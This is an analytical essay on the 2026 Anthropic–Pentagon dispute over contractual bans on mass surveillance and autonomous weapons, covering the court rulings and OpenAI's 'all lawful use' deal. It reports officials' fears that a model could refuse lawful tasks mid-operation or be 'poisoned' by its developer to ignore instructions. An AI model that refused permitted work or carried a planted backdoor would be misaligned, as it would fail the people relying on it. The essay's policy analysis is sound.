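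Luckey would go further. *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026) describes an interview in which he said that a defence company which goes beyond the law in choosing whom it works with wants a "corporatocracy". His argument also assumes that a company may not decline lawful business, which Ball and Rinehart don't accept. The public doesn't seem to share his view either. Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies restricting military use of their AI as to say the military should use it however it wants. The poll has no legal force, though, and different wording might have produced a different result.

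### A veto over missions or a limit on a product

When Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation, he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military (*Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A veto would let the supplier decide whether each operation may go ahead, whereas the supplier sets a limit on its product in advance, and the limit is the same for every operation. A commander whose model is not allowed to fire weapons by itself knows this beforehand and can plan to use something else.

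Leamer (2026) argued in The Washington Times that radar, jet engines and GPS came without a corporate veto. He is right about vetoes, since a company that has delivered a missile does not approve its target. GPS is an odd example, though, because the government owns and runs it. But ordinary weapons have many product limits. A missile has a maximum range, and an engine has temperatures beyond which its maker won't vouch for it. Manufacturers can also decline a line of work, as Google did in 2018 when it left Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage.

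Arms makers do not usually forbid, by contract, a lawful use that their product can perform. Anthropic's usage policy did forbid some lawful uses, so the department has a point when it says, as Semafor reported, that it wants to treat AI like any other weapon or technology it buys. But the comparison is imperfect, because a missile's design determines most of what anyone can do with it, while the same language model can translate a letter, plan an air strike or profile a citizen. The model's maker can restrict it only through training, filters or written terms. A trained refusal is fairly close to an engineering limit, but a contract ban has no close equivalent in the arms trade.

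Anthropic's two limits were written as product limits, but in practice they could have become something like a veto. Michael told Pirate Wires (2026) that whenever he raised a case outside the terms, Anthropic insisted on making the decision itself. If he is right, the military would have needed the company's permission for any use close to the limits. Words like "mass" and "fully autonomous" create the same problem because somebody has to interpret them, possibly during an operation. The objection is therefore strong against limits with discretionary exceptions, but much weaker against a clear limit that both sides interpret in advance.

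Some officials objected to more than vetoes. One raised the possibility of making Anthropic change its product, telling Axios that the government might force the company to adapt its model "without any safeguards", according to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake by threatening Anthropic*.

### A refusal during an operation

The battlefield argument begins with the raid of 3 January 2026, in which American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro and reportedly used Claude through Palantir. Afterwards someone at Anthropic asked Palantir about the raid, and Michael says Anthropic implied that it might withdraw the software or add a guardrail if it disliked such uses. Anthropic calls that account false and says it has had only routine technical discussions with its partners. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology saw nothing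 wrong with asking. She told DefenseScoop that the technology fails in unpredictable ways, so a supplier has good reason to want to know what its customer is doing (*Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’*, 2026).

*Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Michael told a podcast he imagined "some refusal" during the next raid leaving troops at risk. He argues that forces will rely on a model when they have only seconds or minutes to act, and that a supplier's limits could stop the model at that moment, with no time to negotiate, so the department must remove the limits beforehand.

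Michael supports this argument with scenarios. In one, a hypersonic missile is 90 seconds away and no human can react fast enough. In another, hundreds of drones attack a base at night. Michael says Anthropic was willing to make exceptions for both, but wanted a phone call each time a case like the missile attack arose. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic called the account of the phone call "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. Michael says 20 people in the room can confirm his version. The published accounts do not establish who is right.

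His case doesn't depend on the phone call. He says he inherited 25 pages of restrictions, including a ban on planning strikes with missiles or bombs. Planning such strikes is ordinary work for a military, and a supplier that forbids it has arguably sold the wrong product. According to SecurityWeek, he also said that exceptions can't fix the problem because he can't predict everything the department might use AI for over the next 20 years.

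The argument is weakest in moving from "a refusal could cost lives" to "the contract must allow any lawful use". Wiblin notes that the existing contract did not let Anthropic cut the military off suddenly. Common Dreams reported that, before the ban, chief executive Dario Amodei also offered the department a smooth transition to another supplier if it wanted one. The more realistic danger is that the model itself refuses. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's two limits were both in its contract and in safeguards built into the models, and new contract wording doesn't change a model's weights. To avoid a refusal in combat, the department would have to test the model on realistic missions, commission a variant if it refuses too much, and keep a backup.

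A model's errors can also kill people. Amodei's stated reason for the limit on autonomous weapons was that frontier models are "not reliable enough" to power them. Michael replies that the risk depends on the task. The Republic quotes him calling an autonomous missile interception low-risk "because it's in space", where the system only has to hit something on its way to attack. That reasoning is sensible for missile defence, but it wouldn't justify letting a model choose targets in a city. Rinehart adds that the department asked for broader rights while cutting the tests that would have helped it judge when to trust the model.

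### Dependence on one supplier

Until early 2026, Claude was the only frontier model authorised for classified work. Michael said the Pentagon's leaders had a "whoa moment" when they discovered this, because one company's change of policy could affect operations everywhere. In NSPM-11, President Trump made the same complaint about relying on a single vendor. Michael also worried that a rogue developer might "poison the model" by training it to hallucinate or ignore instructions.

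Michael is right that relying on one model was dangerous, and the danger had little to do with Anthropic's ethics. He said as much in September, when he told reporters that it would have been a mistake even without a dispute, because the supplier might have fallen behind its competitors (reported by Vincent).

But the department can avoid dependence by using several suppliers, which makes any one company's limits matter less. By September it had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic. Michael said that users of the Maven targeting system preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. If so, Anthropic's terms could delay the department for some months but could not constrain it indefinitely. The delay still mattered, because the military was using Claude to help identify targets in the war with Iran.

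The need for backup suppliers gives some support to the demand for any lawful use. Michael wants every supplier on "the same exact terms", and a model that forbids a task can't serve as a backup for it. But the department needs only two or three suppliers willing to do each kind of work, not every supplier's agreement to everything. The fear of a poisoned model doesn't support the demand, because a saboteur could work at a company that has signed an "any lawful use" clause as easily as at one that hasn't.

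### Whether existing law already forbids the abuses

Michael says that the country has "a robust set of laws about surveillance" and that the department has regulated autonomous weapons for years. He calls the worry about both a red herring. The Washington Examiner's *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR* argues that if mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal, a company that agrees to "all lawful purposes" has the protection it wants. One could reply that, in that case, the department would have lost nothing by writing the limit into the contract. Michael would presumably answer that he objects to a company setting the rule, even a harmless one.

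The main rule on autonomous weapons is the department's own Directive 3000.09, which requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, whose anonymous writers consulted a national-security lawyer, points out that the directive leaves "appropriate" undefined and that the department can rewrite it. Trump has since ordered an update within 90 days of his June memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) suggests that the new version might relax the standard for non-lethal or lower-risk systems and keep a human in the loop for lethal ones.

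A defence ministry has to be able to revise its rules as weapons change, and Michael says the military is working out levels of autonomy to match the risk. That is a fair reply to the charge of bad faith, but because the rules can change, a supplier can't treat today's directive as a lasting protection. Lawful use normally means whatever is lawful at the time of use. OpenAI says its contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, but the lawyer consulted for *All Lawful Use* doubted that reading.

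The executive branch also interprets the law for itself, sometimes in secret. After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush's legal advisers claimed he had inherent power to authorise mass collection of phone and internet records without warrants. Defenders of the Pentagon's position can point out that the government corrected itself. Justice Department officials threatened to resign, courts began supervising the programme, and Congress eventually ended it. They can add that a company has no special authority to interpret statutes and often lacks the clearance to see the facts. Both points are reasonable, but the correction took more than a decade, and Congress acted only after Edward Snowden's leak.

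Michael's claim that "we've always complied" is harder to defend. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* describes how, during the Vietnam War, the Army used about 1,500 agents to monitor civil-rights and anti-war groups and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. Secrecy also makes compliance hard to check today. Much of what the public knows about bulk collection under Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence, comes from Snowden's documents, according to a companion article in Just Security.

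Amodei objects that where AI surveillance is legal, "this is only because the law has not yet caught up" (statement quoted in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem*, 2026). In *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders accept that the Pentagon should maximise its capabilities within the law, and conclude that the law needs strengthening. Michael could agree that Congress should write new rules, but he would then no longer be claiming that existing law is enough.

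### An example: buying data on Americans

Suppose a military intelligence office wants to find people in the United States with ties to a foreign group that the government has designated as terrorist. It buys a year of smartphone location records and browsing histories from a data broker. Then it asks a model to combine them with social-media posts and list the group's likely supporters.

Government agencies hold that they need a warrant to compel a company to disclose location data, but not to buy similar records on the open market. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant before the government could compel phone companies to hand over seven days of location history. In June 2026, it extended that reasoning to shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States*. Just Security lists several reported military purchases, including one in which Special Operations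 Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads.

The office also needs a lawful purpose. Executive Order 12333 allows the department to gather foreign intelligence, and the search has that purpose here because the group is foreign. A search for the president's critics, with no foreign connection, would be much harder to justify. But Just Security warns that the administration has used terrorist designations in ways that could bring domestic organisations under this authority because of very weak foreign ties.

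A 2024 policy framework on data handling calls for agencies to give extra protection to "sensitive" commercial data. Each agency decides whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information, or more than a minimal amount showing their "pattern of life", and chooses which protections to apply. One option is to delete information about Americans, but language models have re-identified people in datasets stripped of identifying details.

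None of these rules specifically forbids the last step, the model's analysis. Older software mostly linked records that shared a name or a phone number. A language model can also infer political views from posts that never state them, and do so for far more people than a team of analysts could. Some of its guesses will be wrong, which could put innocent people on a watchlist.

Anthropic's terms would have prohibited that step. According to a New York Times account summarised by The Spokesman-Review, the company agreed to let the National Security Agency use Claude on material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but refused to allow the collection and analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans. The government specifically wanted to include geolocation and web-browsing data, according to a passage from the same account quoted by Scott, who directs surveillance oversight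 at the Electronic Privacy Information Center. Anthropic therefore accepted work on intercepted communications, which a statute governs, but refused work on commercial data, where the statutes have a gap.

The ban would have had a narrow effect. The office could still have bought the data and analysed it with older tools or another company's model. The contract would have prohibited it from using Claude for the analysis, and the agency's lawyers would have had to take that into account. Claude might also have refused, because Fortune reported that Anthropic had built safeguards for its two limits into the models.

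Michael finds the objection absurd because AI companies themselves buy databases and scrape the internet. "I can't do that?" he asked. His complaint about a double standard is partly fair, but an AI company can't put anyone on a government watchlist. He also says mass surveillance is a matter for the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security and "not our business", although the National Security Agency is part of his department.

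The claim that existing law already forbids the feared abuse is wrong for purchased data, unless surveillance is defined to exclude data the government buys. Michael can still say that Congress knows about these purchases and has not banned them. The House passed a bill to restrict them in 2024, but the Senate never took it up. Congress's inaction is a respectable reason for the department to insist on its legal rights, but Michael would then be relying on the accountability argument and giving up the claim that the law already protects Americans from this use.

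## The case for use limits written into the contract

Anthropic accepts that the military, not a private company, makes military decisions. It sells widely to defence and intelligence agencies and relaxes its usage policy for those it has vetted, but it wants the contract to forbid a few uses even where the law allows them. By early 2026, only the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare were still in dispute. The dispute led to two lawsuits. One court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic, and another upheld the company's exclusion from defence work.

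### Looser rules for selected agencies

Anthropic announced the first exceptions to its use restrictions in 2024, when Claude 3 was its current model family. They were for foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic's present rules, on a help page dated 16 March 2026, say it may agree to an exception if it judges that the remaining restrictions and the safeguards are enough to contain the harm.

Three of the five criteria for these exceptions concern the agency itself. One of them, how much independent and democratic oversight the agency is under, requires a company to grade public institutions, which is close to what Emil Michael objects to. The page also has no scoring rule, so an agency can't work out in advance whether it qualifies.

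Even an agency that qualifies may not use Claude for disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship, domestic surveillance or malicious cyber operations. Anthropic's equivalent list from 2024 did not include domestic surveillance, but both lists only give examples, so it may have been banned before it was listed.

Anthropic's 2024 announcement restricted the exceptions to ASL-2 models. This excluded no models at the time because Anthropic had not yet activated ASL-3 for any of them. The same sentence was still on the help page in early June 2026, although Anthropic had by then stopped organising its safety policy around ASL levels.

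Anthropic does not seem to have explained publicly how this restriction fits its newer models. Read literally, it lets agencies use them, but only under the ordinary usage policy. In April 2026, the National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos, a new model that Anthropic released for defensive cybersecurity, and it could perhaps do defensive work with Mythos without an exception. Because the public page doesn't match the Department of Defense's own terms on cyber operations, the sentence stating the restriction is most likely outdated and the real terms are probably in contracts the public can't read, although the Claude Gov models of the time could also have been at ASL-2.

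Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, about three months after the Department of Defense had started using it. The company offers these models only to customers who work in classified environments. It says they "refuse less when engaging with classified information", understand intelligence and defence documents better, and are stronger in the languages and cybersecurity data that such agencies need. A model that refuses less often to work with classified documents is not necessarily more willing to explain how to make a nerve agent. Anthropic adds that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, but the announcement includes no test results or refusal rates that would let readers check this.

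### From GenAI.mil to the ultimatum

In the autumn of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. From 4 December, chief executive Dario Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft wording on the remaining two restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later called these private negotiations consistently respectful.

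The ban on autonomous warfare covered weapons that a model controls from start to finish. As an example of what Claude could do, the D.C. Circuit described it identifying a military target, determining that the conditions for an attack are met and launching the strike. The surveillance ban covered large-scale analysis of Americans, including analysis of the commercial bulk data that agencies can buy without a warrant.

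On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, described the meeting in a declaration that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said he had many other suppliers, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

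If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and keep it from working with any agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the restrictions. The act lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

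Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that Anthropic had never objected to any particular military operation but could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump used Truth Social to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though agencies such as the Department of Defense had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On its face, that would have stopped an aircraft maker with military contracts from using Claude for payroll.

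The formal paperwork came after the posts. Michael's four-page risk memorandum is dated 2 March, one business day later. Hegseth signed the designation under two statutes on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in California and Washington.

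### The two designations

Anthropic needed two lawsuits because Congress requires challenges under one of the statutes to go directly to the D.C. Circuit. The statutes have similar purposes, but differences in their wording turned out to matter.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
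| Notice to the supplier | None in the statute, but the Secretary must explain the decision to Congress | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld, 25 September 2026 |

### Judge Lin's rulings

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction in the California case. It blocked the designation challenged there and Hegseth's ban on contractors, and it barred agencies from complying with Trump's order. If the Pentagon had real security concerns, she wrote, it "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Her order left it free to do so. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until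 the D.C. Circuit ruled.

Her final ruling, on 27 August, rested mainly on retaliation. The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing a company for its speech on public matters, even during a contract negotiation. Michael's memorandum made her task easier because it listed his reasons in order. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on limits beyond the law, again when it asked for an "approval role" in operations, and again when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

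The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the department acted only after the company refused the contract term. It argued that a quiet refusal would have had the same result. Lin was not persuaded, because the department had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for two years, and in that time had granted the company a Top Secret clearance and recorded no supply-chain concern. The timing alone fits either account, since the refusal and the publicity came in the same week, but the memorandum is harder for the government to explain.

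Lin also found little evidence for the risk itself. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access a model once the department has deployed it. The government did not contest this, and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California answered that many defence IT vendors could try the same thing, and that the department tests each new Claude model and decides whether to install it.

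Lin read § 3252 as a law about covert acts, not open arguments over contract terms. She also found procedural failures. The department's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. Hegseth's letters to Congress omitted the discussion of milder measures that the statute requires. Anthropic, a domestic company, had no chance to respond before the government excluded it.

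The government won on some points. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and she found for several agencies that had done nothing relevant or had taken only interim steps. She also said the department could choose whatever AI supplier it liked.

### The D.C. Circuit's rulings

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic from the start. On 8 April, Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao refused to suspend the other designation during the case, but agreed to hear the case quickly. Their order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

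On 25 September Katsas and Rao upheld the designation. They held that the word "manipulate" does not imply a bad motive, so a supplier can be a risk under § 4713 even if it acts openly and for good reasons. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, on this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation by training restrictions into it.

The majority cited evidence that this could hurt the department: Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a dispute had arisen over whether the contract barred its use in an overseas operation. Katsas concluded that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might stop Claude from doing work that the department considered necessary and contractually authorised (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*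 (2026)).

On the constitutional claims, the majority held that the department acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported regulating AI. It also found that prompt notice after the decision, with a fair chance to contest it, satisfied due process.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

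The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other statute, so the rulings differ partly because the statutes are worded differently. But the courts also read the same events differently. Lin found that the argument over the overseas operation consisted of one unnamed Anthropic executive questioning Claude's use while talking to a software vendor. Nobody at Anthropic tried to stop the operation, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. The majority treated the episode as a reason to doubt that Claude would work when needed.

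The majority's reading of § 4713 is defensible, since "any person" is plainly wider than "an adversary". But "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and lawyers usually interpret a general word at the end of a list in light of the words before it. Under the majority's definition, every AI developer manipulates its product, because developers use training to determine what a model will do. The ruling doesn't automatically make every supplier a risk, because the Secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures aren't reasonably available. But those findings become the main protection, and courts rarely second-guess them in national-security cases.

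Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers almost any contractor. It also challenges the lack of advance notice, the ruling on due process and the finding on retaliation. Foretek (2026) reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that former CIA director Leon Panetta and others supported Anthropic. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal question.

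Two days later the request was still pending. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but they show that the court is willing to overrule its panels.

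At that point, the Pentagon could keep Claude off its systems and out of its contractors' defence work. The D.C. Circuit's ruling did not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the federal government, and Lin's ruling against Hegseth's wider boycott remained in effect.

### The reasons for a contractual limit

Anthropic's best argument for the ban on autonomous weapons is technical. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told Michael that the company's proposals were based on its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and were not an attempt to second-guess military expertise. A language model can misjudge a situation in ways its developer has seen in testing but a commander has not. When the model has tools and nobody checks each step, it can act on a mistake before anyone notices. A supplier that believes its product isn't safe for a task has an ordinary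 reason to exclude that task in the contract.

If models become reliable enough to select targets, a ban based on their unreliability should end, or at least need another justification. The argument for such a ban also depends on the supplier knowing something that the customer doesn't. The department runs its own tests on prompts that imitate its missions, without Anthropic's supervision, so it may know more than the company about how Claude performs in those jobs. Anthropic probably knows more about how its models fail in general. The two kinds of knowledge would be more useful together, which is a reason for joint testing as well as for a contractual ban.

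The argument for limits on surveillance is different, because a model could be dangerous precisely by working well. Anthropic made the technical point that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but its main concern was that AI makes surveillance possible on a scale existing law was not written for. The gap in the rules on purchased data supports this. A contract can apply a limit now, while Congress would need years to write one, if it ever did. But the contract's limit covers only one company's model and lasts only as long as the contract.

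Anthropic also has a moral reason to keep the limits. It told the court that removing them would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". That is a good reason for the company to turn down business, but it gives the department no reason to accept the limits, and an official who disagrees with Anthropic's values can fairly say so.

The strongest practical evidence for contractual limits is that the arrangement had worked. Anthropic says government customers gave only positive feedback about Claude's performance, outside the negotiations over the restrictions. That weakens the claim that a military cannot operate under a supplier's limits, though the department might not yet have wanted to do anything the two bans prohibited. Michael's complaint about 25 pages of restrictions is partly out of date, since Anthropic had offered to give up nearly all of them.

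### Objections to the limits

The most common objection is that a company should not set public policy through its contracts. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief on the government's side that the D.C. Circuit lists in its opinion. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses". Like the veto argument, this objection is strongest if the supplier decides cases as they arise. Michael has sworn that Anthropic's leaders asked for such real-time decisions at a meeting on 4 December 2025, though Anthropic denies the version of the story involving missile defence. A ban with no exceptions would avoid these decisions but would be less flexible in an emergency.

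Enforcement is a more serious weakness because Anthropic can't see the department's prompts. If an office used Claude to profile Americans in bulk, the company would probably learn about it from a leak, a contractor or a journalist. The limit might still influence the department's lawyers and give a worried employee a specific violation to report. But a customer determined to ignore it could do so for a long time.

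A supplier without access to the logs can ask its partners what they are doing. Anthropic apparently did something like this when its executive questioned Claude's use in the overseas operation. Michael lists that questioning in his memorandum among the reasons for treating the company as a threat. Other suppliers may conclude it is safer not to ask, and a contractual limit would then depend almost entirely on the customer's honesty.

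Building the limit into the model would make it harder to ignore, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes that legally dangerous. Anthropic's inability to enforce its policy or reach a deployed model helped it in California, because this undermined the claim that it could sabotage an operation, but in Washington the restrictions it had trained into Claude supported the case against it. Unless the full court changes the ruling, a supplier has to choose between a written limit it can't verify and a trained one that might help the government exclude it. Stating each trained restriction in the contract would reduce the risk of exclusion, because the department could then hardly claim to be surprised by a refusal.

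Competitors can also make the limit pointless. *US court suspends Pentagon sanctions against Anthropic* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department soon after the break. If only one supplier keeps a ban, the main effect is to change which company's model does the work. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but that does not bind their employers. If several leading suppliers insisted on the same limit, the department would have to negotiate or do without the best models. So far they haven't, and Anthropic's experience gives them a reason not to try. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026.

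Anthropic can still reasonably defend its own conduct by saying that a supplier isn't responsible for what its rivals sell. But a limit in one company's contract is a weak way to protect Americans from surveillance or keep humans in control of weapons unless other suppliers adopt it or Congress makes it law.

### The dispute was not about dangerous knowledge

The two contested limits did not concern instructions for making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The public record does not show the department asking for help with a pathogen, and neither court had to decide whether an agency should receive answers that the public can't get. This is easy to miss when people cite the case as a fight over "AI safeguards" in general.

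According to its petition, Anthropic had agreed to drop every restriction in its usage policy except two. If that is right, it would also have given up its separate contractual bans on designing weapons. The model's trained refusals would have remained, as would the legal ban on developing biological weapons. Anthropic therefore seems not to have regarded the contract as its main protection against CBRN misuse by this customer.

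The government repeatedly cited the CDC's trouble with refusals in the commercial version of Claude as evidence that Anthropic's models might fail a federal user. This was the closest the litigation came to biology. At most, the episode is a reason not to give specialists a model configured for the public.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could still affect CBRN safeguards. The majority cited Claude's inability to help make such weapons as an example of a restriction built into the model, and held that building in restrictions can count as manipulation under § 4713. A future defence secretary might use this reasoning against a supplier whose model refuses to help with defensive work on nerve agents. That argument would be weaker if the supplier had disclosed the refusal and the department had accepted it in the contract, because the majority was concerned with functions the department believed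 it had paid for.

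## The case for accepting lawful use and keeping the technical safeguards

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed that the Department of Defense may use its models on classified networks for all lawful purposes, a term Anthropic had refused. The agreement came hours after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI says it kept control over how it builds the models and where they run. Under this approach, the government chooses among lawful missions, and the supplier relies on refusals, misuse classifiers and its own staff to prevent the few uses it won't support.

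OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, states the position most fully. OpenAI claims that the deal has "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments", including Anthropic's. It argues that other developers had weakened their guardrails for national-security work and relied mainly on usage policies. That is partly true of Claude Gov, whose monitor can't block anything, but Claude was still trained to refuse some requests.

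OpenAI says it didn't seek classified work earlier because its safeguards weren't ready. It also wanted to calm the dispute, so it asked the department to offer the same terms to every developer and told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk.

### The red lines and the protections behind them

OpenAI's three red lines bar the department from using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems, which score citizens on their behaviour. Anthropic had been insisting on versions of the first two.

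One protection is that the agreement covers only cloud deployment, in which the model runs in a data centre and users send it requests. OpenAI will not install models on edge devices, the computers inside drones, vehicles and other equipment in the field, so a drone that loses its connection would lose access to the model. Cloud deployment also gives OpenAI a single point where it can screen all requests, although on a classified network that point is behind the air gap.

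The screening is part of what OpenAI calls its safety stack, which consists of its technical safeguards and the controls around them. The company says it has "full discretion" over the stack, will run and update the classifiers itself, and is not supplying "guardrails off" models. According to Fortune (2026), chief executive Sam Altman told a staff meeting on the day of the deal that if the model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply.

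If Altman described the terms correctly, the department made a large concession by agreeing that a classifier may block answers to questions the contract permits, such as an intelligence analyst's question about a nerve agent. OpenAI would then have much of the practical power that Anthropic wanted, without a written ban that Emil Michael, the department's chief negotiator, could call a veto.

OpenAI also sends people. Cleared engineers work alongside government users, and cleared safety and alignment researchers are "in the loop". The company has not explained whether these researchers approve new uses in advance or only review some of them later. (How much misuse they could see on a classified network is a separate question.)

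Finally, OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier usually has to keep working and claim compensation when the government is in breach, though an other transaction agreement can give the supplier wider rights. In a May letter to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) made the milder promise to "work with the Department to remediate" any use that violated the terms. It also said that the contract's restrictions were only one protection among several. OpenAI described the technical guardrails in the future tense in that letter, ten weeks after the deal, so it may still have been building them.

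### The March amendment on surveillance

OpenAI's published extract from the February contract prohibited "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". Axios' *Scoop* pointed out that location records, browsing histories and financial data that the government buys from brokers might not count as "private". Anthropic's talks had failed over this kind of data. The public reaction was hostile. The EFF, a digital-rights group, cited early reports that people were uninstalling ChatGPT at a rate nearly 300% higher than before. Altman, who later called the rushed announcement "opportunistic and sloppy", went back to Michael to rework the contract.

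On 2 March OpenAI published two new sentences. One provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. The other records the department's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with "commercially acquired" personal information. Axios reported at the time that the two sides had not yet formally signed the language.

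The amendment therefore covers purchased data, at least on paper. OpenAI seems to have obtained in three days a promise that the department had refused to give Anthropic for months. A Pentagon official told Axios this proved that the earlier dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". Another possibility is that the department agreed because the new wording barely restricts it.

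Most of the doubt concerns the word "intentionally". Intelligence agencies distinguish targeting a person from incidental collection, which means picking up that person's data while targeting someone else. For example, an office might buy phone-location records to trace a foreign group's contacts and ask the model to find everyone who met its members. If the records covered thousands of Americans and some appeared in the answer, the office could say that it was looking for foreigners and never meant to monitor Americans. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) cites a precedent from 2013, when the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, told the Senate that the NSA did "not wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. A few months later, Edward Snowden's documents showed that the NSA routinely did collect such data.

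A qualifier like this is reasonable, because without one a single accidental search result could put the department in breach. But the drafters could also have prohibited reckless surveillance, which would have covered an office that ignored an obvious risk.

The published text doesn't define "surveillance" either. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept he doubted that the Pentagon would apply the word to dossiers that a model compiles on citizens from government and commercial databases. Carson isn't a neutral witness, because he co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, but the ambiguity is clear from the text itself.

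OpenAI also announced that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services. That would be the most concrete limit in the deal, because it is much easier to check which agency has an account than what an analyst intended. But its legal status is unclear, because it doesn't appear in the two published sentences and OpenAI writes on its page that the department "affirmed" it. OpenAI says that work for these agencies would need a new agreement, whereas Altman wrote of a "follow-on modification", which sounds easier to arrange. OpenAI's national-security chief, Katrina Mulligan, has said she would want to work with the NSA under the right safeguards.

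Carson doesn't believe the exclusion is in the contract, because it would keep OpenAI's models out of intelligence analysis for the war with Iran. That inference is weaker than it looks, because military commands have their own intelligence staffs, who could presumably use the models even if the NSA couldn't.

### A weapon that selects its own target

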